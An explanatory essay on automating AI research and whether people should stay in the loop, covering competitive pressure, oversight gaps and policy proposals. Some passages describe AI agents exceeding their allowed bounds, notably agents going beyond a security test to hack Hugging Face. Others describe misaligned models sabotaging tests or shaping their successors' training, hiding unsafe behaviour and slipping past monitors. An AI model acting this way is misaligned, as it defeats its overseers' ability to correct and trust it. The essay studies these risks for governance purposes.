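A result can still count as autonomous if people gave some guidance, depending on how much of the search the guidance removed. A doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a topic still gets credit for the thesis. Similarly, an instruction to look for unusual enzymes in public databases leaves nearly everything to the agents. If a biologist first narrows 10,000 candidate families to ten, the agents may still do thousands of hours of work but contribute much less of the judgment. Choosing which result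 to announce also counts. If the agents returned 200 candidates and a biologist recognised the interesting one, the biologist made an important part of the discovery.

Judging whether a candidate was interesting was especially hard here because, as of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did. Anthropic could clear up much of the dispute by publishing the agents' instructions and the full list of candidates they returned, and by rerunning the search with only a general instruction.

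## Arguments for and against removing people from AI development

A company whose AI no longer needed human researchers could still choose to keep them, but some writers expect competition to take that choice away. Their prediction gives no reason to want this outcome, just as someone can predict that rival fishing fleets will empty a lake without recommending it.

### The prediction that competition will remove people

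Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand the remaining human tasks to AI agents until nobody is left in the loop. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A process can only run as fast as its slowest stage allows, as Amdahl's law implies.
2. As AI takes over the other stages, the ones that people still do become the slowest.
3. A company that automates those stages too will get ahead of one that does not, and its lead may be permanent.
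4. Competing companies therefore cannot accept the delay and will remove the people.

The pressure to remove people grows as more of the work is automated. Suppose a project has ten stages of ten hours each, and AI can do any of them almost instantly. Automating the first stage cuts the project from 100 hours to 90 and makes it 11% faster. Automating the ninth cuts it from 20 hours to 10 and doubles the speed. Replacing the last few people therefore gives the largest speedups, even if they work as fast as they always did.

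A company's lead in AI could be permanent because the AI it builds can do more AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead automates its scarcest and most valuable labour first. In a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic expects that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

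They also write that companies expect to complete the process in 2027 or 2028. One of their two sources for those dates is OpenAI's September announcement. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so the company could meet it with people still reviewing and approving the work.

### How much time people cost

The best evidence that people have become the bottleneck is Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August, the agents that employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. One engineer quoted in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) complained of having "an army of Claudes, with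 every one asking for my attention".

The study also found that Claude spends around 80% of session time waiting for a person. Without the wait, a 100-minute session would still take 20 minutes, so sessions can become at most five times as fast, and only if Claude would have done equally well without the person's answers.

Fortune's article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead describes the figure as 80% of session *delays*. If delays took up half of a session, waiting for people would take up 40% of it, and ending the wait would make the session only about 1.7 times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's own wording, which refers to the sessions themselves, so the fivefold limit is probably right.

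However, not all idle time is delay. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, measured how long coding agents wait after finishing a response for the next message. The median wait was about 86 seconds, and 90% of waits lasted about 15 minutes or less. The average was around 40 minutes because some people left sessions open for hours or days, and one came back after a month. The longest tenth of waits therefore made up at least about two thirds of all idle time. Some of these long waits are real delays, such as when an agent asks a question at seven in the evening and gets an answer the next morning. In others, the agent had probably finished its work, and the person came back later with a new request.

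An idle agent also matters little if its user has others. A researcher with five sessions that each work a fifth of the time has, on average, one agent working at any moment. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Anthropic's study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Sessions are also only part of AI development. If a new model takes a month of sessions and then a three-month training run, making the sessions five times as fast would cut the total from four months to 3.2.

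### Objections to the prediction

Computing power may limit AI development more than people do. If agent sessions never waited, running the same number of them would take about five times as much computing power, and the agents would also request many more experiments. Pistillo and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that "all the most brilliant people in the world", with a hundredth of one company's computing power, would probably make less progress than the company makes today. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and they may get better at it.

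If computing power were scarce, many human checks would not slow AI development. When an experiment has to wait two days for chips, someone can spend those days looking for flaws in the plan without delaying it. But the shortage would also make it more important to choose experiments well, so a company would want the best available judge to choose them, and that may not always be a person.

For now, people improve the results. Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step than its researchers 64% of the time, but only at moments when they had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose well four times out of five and both rates hold, a model that replaced them at every step would make a better choice than they did about 29% of the time. Some of its other choices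 might be as good as theirs, but the test would not count those as wins. A company that removed these researchers would spend less time waiting for them but would probably get worse research.

Good direction can also reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. Experts may bring tasks that are easier to delegate, but an agent probably needs to ask fewer questions when someone who understands the problem gives it clear instructions. This objection stops applying once AI reaches what Cotra calls supremacy, when removing people improves the output.

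Laws and agreements could change the competition between AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that regulation shapes market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. A company 30 days ahead of its rival would fall 30 days behind if it alone had to wait 60 days before using a new model, but it would keep its lead if both had to wait. Companies therefore have much less reason to resist a delay that applies to everyone, and some have asked for one. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when he called for slower development in September 2026, while policymakers struggled to agree.

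An agreement between countries would be much harder to enforce. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expects it would slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did too, but thinks a pause by one company would mainly change which company led.

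Companies sometimes accept delays that their rivals don't share. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer. These delays show that "cannot accept the delay" is too strong, but they do not refute the prediction, because they are short and both companies could tolerate them. The prediction is most convincing for tasks that AI does better than people, at companies with spare computing power, where no rule binds their rivals.

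### Whether removing people would be a good thing

The case for removing people from AI development is that the benefits of AI would arrive sooner and that AI could do the safety research that people have not managed to do.

The first benefit could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other new technologies forward by years or decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later (Amodei, 2026). If a disease kills a million people a year and a 60-day wait delays its cure by the full 60 days, about 164,000 more people die.

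Someone who takes the lives lost by waiting seriously should take small risks of catastrophe equally seriously. The same wait would, on average, save more lives than were lost to it if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 50,000. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, or show that a given wait would lower it. Still, the comparison shows that the benefits of speed are not enough to rule out waiting, even for someone who counts only lives.

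The delay to a cure would also usually be shorter than the delay to the AI. Suppose a drug needs two years of AI development and then eight years of laboratory work and clinical trials. Halving the AI development time would save one year out of ten. Most of that saving would come from AI doing the work rather than from removing the people who approve it. A three-day approval adds less than 2% to a six-month project, though it would add much more if the project shrank to a week.

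The argument about safety research is harder to assess. Anthropic thinks sufficiently capable and well-aligned models might find solutions to alignment that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they could not. People slow down safety research as they do everything else, so keeping them involved could mean that safety falls behind. But Chan and colleagues warn that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. An agent can test in an afternoon whether a change makes a model better at mathematics, but a model that seems safer may only have become better at hiding unsafe behavior.

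Relying on AI to solve alignment is also somewhat circular, since people would need to trust the AI that did the research. They could avoid part of the problem by giving agents questions whose answers are easy to check. This would justify automating a lot of safety research, but people would still have to check the answers, so it is a poor argument for removing them.

### Whether people could catch inherited faults

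The main safety argument for keeping people has three premises:

1. Nobody can yet verify that an AI system is aligned.
2. A misaligned system that helps develop its successor may pass its faults on.
3. People involved in the work could catch those faults before they spread.

Few people at the leading companies would dispute the first premise. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

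An AI model can pass its faults to its successor unintentionally. AI already filters training data and supplies some of the scores that models learn from. If a model rates flattering answers too highly, and a company uses it to score its successor's practice answers, the successor will learn to flatter. Pistillo and colleagues are more concerned about a misaligned agent that deliberately influences the training of its successor or sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem. They call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the faults of the previous one and is more capable than it.

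It is unknown whether faults would grow over generations of models. If a model misbehaves in one action out of a thousand and the rate doubles with each generation, it reaches 6.4% after six generations. If each generation instead removes half of its predecessor's faults, the rate falls to about one in 64,000. Anthropic considers both outcomes possible and adds that developers might not be able to tell which was happening. The evidence for a cycle in which models pass on their faults is still indirect. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents went beyond the bounds of a security test in the summer of 2026 and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can do serious things nobody wanted, but not that a model has passed such behaviour to its successor.

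The third premise is the weakest. People read only a tiny fraction of what agents produce, and they could not read much more. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's agents generated while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody needed to read them because a computer could check the finished proof, but no such check exists for whether a model has good intentions.

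More dedicated safety reviewers would not help much under the present arrangement either, because they see only the cases that AI monitors select for them. Suppose 100 agents do something seriously wrong and the monitors miss ten. The reviewers may judge the other 90 correctly, but they never see the ten. To catch those, they would need some cases that the monitors had not chosen, such as a random sample or reports from engineers who noticed something odd. Monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch, in which case they would miss the faults that nobody was looking for.

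People can check a model more thoroughly just before it starts helping to build the next one. A company trains only a few leading models a year, so skilled people can spend weeks comparing each model's behaviour with its predecessor's, designing tests without the model's help, and deciding what it may use. But standard tests have failed to identify models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the extra time will be worth little without better tests. People can therefore provide a useful check if they have good tests, independent samples and the power to stop a project, but mostly can't if they only read whatever reaches them.

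### Choosing goals and answering for them

Both the prediction and the safety argument depend on what AI can do and how far people can trust it. A separate argument is that people should choose the goals of AI development and answer for the results, because neither is a matter of skill. This argument would apply even if an AI system were perfectly aligned and better than people at every part of AI research.

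Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that training a certain model now would bring a cancer drug two years earlier and put 200,000 people out of work. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about whether to train the model, because one cares more about the patients and the other about the workers. Neither would be making a technical mistake. A system might know more about the consequences and propose better compromises, but that would not give it the right to decide, just as a patient can refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right that it is the best one.

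Decisions also need someone whom others can hold to account. Shareholders can dismiss an executive, a court can fine a company, and voters can remove a minister. A company can switch off an agent that made a terrible decision, but this compensates nobody, and someone still has to explain why the company relied on the agent.

One objection is that people often hand over decisions about goals. Parents name a guardian for their children, and governments let central banks set interest rates. But they usually keep some way to change or end the arrangement. The argument therefore requires only that people set the goals, can revise them, and remain responsible, not that they make the decision at every step. This is close to the idea of meaningful human control.

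The argument also gives no reason to keep people writing code or checking experiments, and it does not show that the right people are deciding now. The patients and workers in the example did not choose the executives who would make the decision. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and observes that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it. If the argument is correct, it supports public authority over the largest decisions at least as much as it supports requiring an executive's approval.

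### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much people achieve. The concept is useful for thinking about whether people can keep up.

Imagine that a company's research needs 1,000 hours of skilled checking a month and gets 600, a gap of 400 hours. The company then automates more of the work. Its agents produce twice as many experiments, which need 2,000 hours, and better tools let its reviewers do the equivalent of 1,200. Oversight has doubled, and so has the gap. If the new agents also make far fewer mistakes, so that each experiment needs only half as much checking, the need falls back to 1,000 hours and the gap disappears. (Hours are a crude unit, since an hour from someone who understands the system is worth many from someone who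 does not.)

Automation could narrow the gap because agents keep detailed records and save researchers time. AI could also help build better oversight tools, and if it makes fewer errors than people, its work needs less checking.

Automation could also widen the gap:

- Agents produce more work, and produce it faster.
- Their results may be harder to understand, for instance if they use new mathematics.
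- A company may employ fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to supervise.
- Each decision matters more if the next model is a bigger step than the last.

Some of these effects depend on what a company chooses. Chan and colleagues note that researchers could use the time they save to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. They also warn that with radically fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous abilities could end up with a few people whom nobody else checks. Society could then have very little oversight of a company, even if the company had excellent oversight of its agents. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking several measures together to see whether the gap is growing or shrinking. They would worry, for example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work.

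Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that people and organisations will keep control as automation spreads, and that controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's jobs. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over much physical labour and people moved to operating and supervising them. They count audits, monitoring, access limits and automatic cut-offs as forms of control, so they do not think a person has to approve every action. They also expect businesses to want control for their own reasons, because AI that often goes wrong is not worth using.

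Anthropic's workforce is changing in roughly this way. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees have turned to "meta-work", such as building tools to show what their agents are doing, and that hiring managers increasingly look for judgment over technical implementation. But people can spend more time on control and still not have enough of it, as the doubled gap illustrates. Commercial pressure also works best on faults that soon cost the company money. Customers will complain about software that crashes, but nobody outside the company can complain about a fault that a model passes to an unreleased successor. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is therefore more convincing for an insurance office that uses AI than for a company that uses AI to build AI.

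### Proposals to keep people involved or slow automation

Current proposals differ in which of the four functions they protect: execution, review, direction-setting or authorization.

**Reserved decisions** protect authorization. A company would publish a list of decisions that only people may make. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the list could include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and retiring a model. Stix and colleagues had earlier proposed a dedicated board and team to supervise how a company uses its own models, which would make it clear who has to decide. If people had to approve only individual experiments that cost over $10 million, agents could spend the same amount on 100 smaller experiments without asking, so a sensible rule would also cap the total. Pistillo and colleagues want companies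 to disclose how much computing power agents can allocate without approval. A cap on that amount would be one of the few measures that protect direction-setting.

Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if the person approves whatever an agent recommends. **Tests with planted errors** address this problem. Planting flaws in proposals, as described earlier, protects authorization, and planting them in agents' finished work protects review. American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results only the regulator knows, or face sanctions. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. They also take up reviewers' time. Anthropic's safety reviewers reportedly read about 50 transcripts a week, so 100 transcripts with planted flaws would take up about two weeks of their reading. Nevertheless, a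 poor result would be the clearest available sign that a human check does not work.

**A waiting period** gives people time to review a new model before it helps to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit as one of five principles for legislation, although Amodei opposes a general pause. Parekh reports that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the company's wait could grow.

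Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. If recursive self-improvement ran through six more generations, as he supposes, these waits would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

Anthropic's 14-day wait also delays its progress by less than 14 days. The rule applies only to the new model and only to capabilities research, so older models can continue that research during the wait. If the new model would have made the work 20% faster, the company loses less than three days. Fourteen days may be long enough for existing checks, since Anthropic says that people almost always review flagged transcripts within a week, but it is too short to invent better checks.

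In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies ask the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees had signed it by the end of that month, and Pistillo and colleagues give the number as 1,386 in November. The letter is meant to let governments slow development if they decide to, so it protects a kind of authorization that no single company can exercise. It does not set a speed or require any human check. Anthropic points out that the countries involved would also have to agree on what triggers a slowdown, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

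Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This would keep authorization with people, because a person's refusal would remain final. But the code cannot guarantee that models will follow it, so it depends on the same alignment training that nobody can yet verify. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published in September, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

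Bills in Congress would give the government some decisions about AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some of the unintended harm their models cause, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

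| Proposal | Function it mainly protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | Authorization | People may approve whatever agents recommend |
| Cap on computing power that agents control | Direction-setting | Agents still choose freely below the cap |
| Planted errors | Review, and authorization if the errors are in proposals | Finds weak checks but does not repair them |
| Waiting period | Review | Needs tests good enough to make use of the time |
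| Employees' letter | Authorization by governments | Asks for tools, with no rule for using them |
| Microsoft's draft code | Authorization | Works only if the model follows it |
| MONITOR Act | Authorization of releases | Companies can use models internally before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Review, authorization and responsibility for harm | Slow to take effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Authorization | No binding safety standards |

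The weakness listed for the MONITOR Act matters especially for AI R&D, because a model can help build its successor for months before the company asks to release it. A company that gained enough from using the model privately might never release it. The waiting period and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators are better suited to this problem because they would apply while the model was still inside the company.
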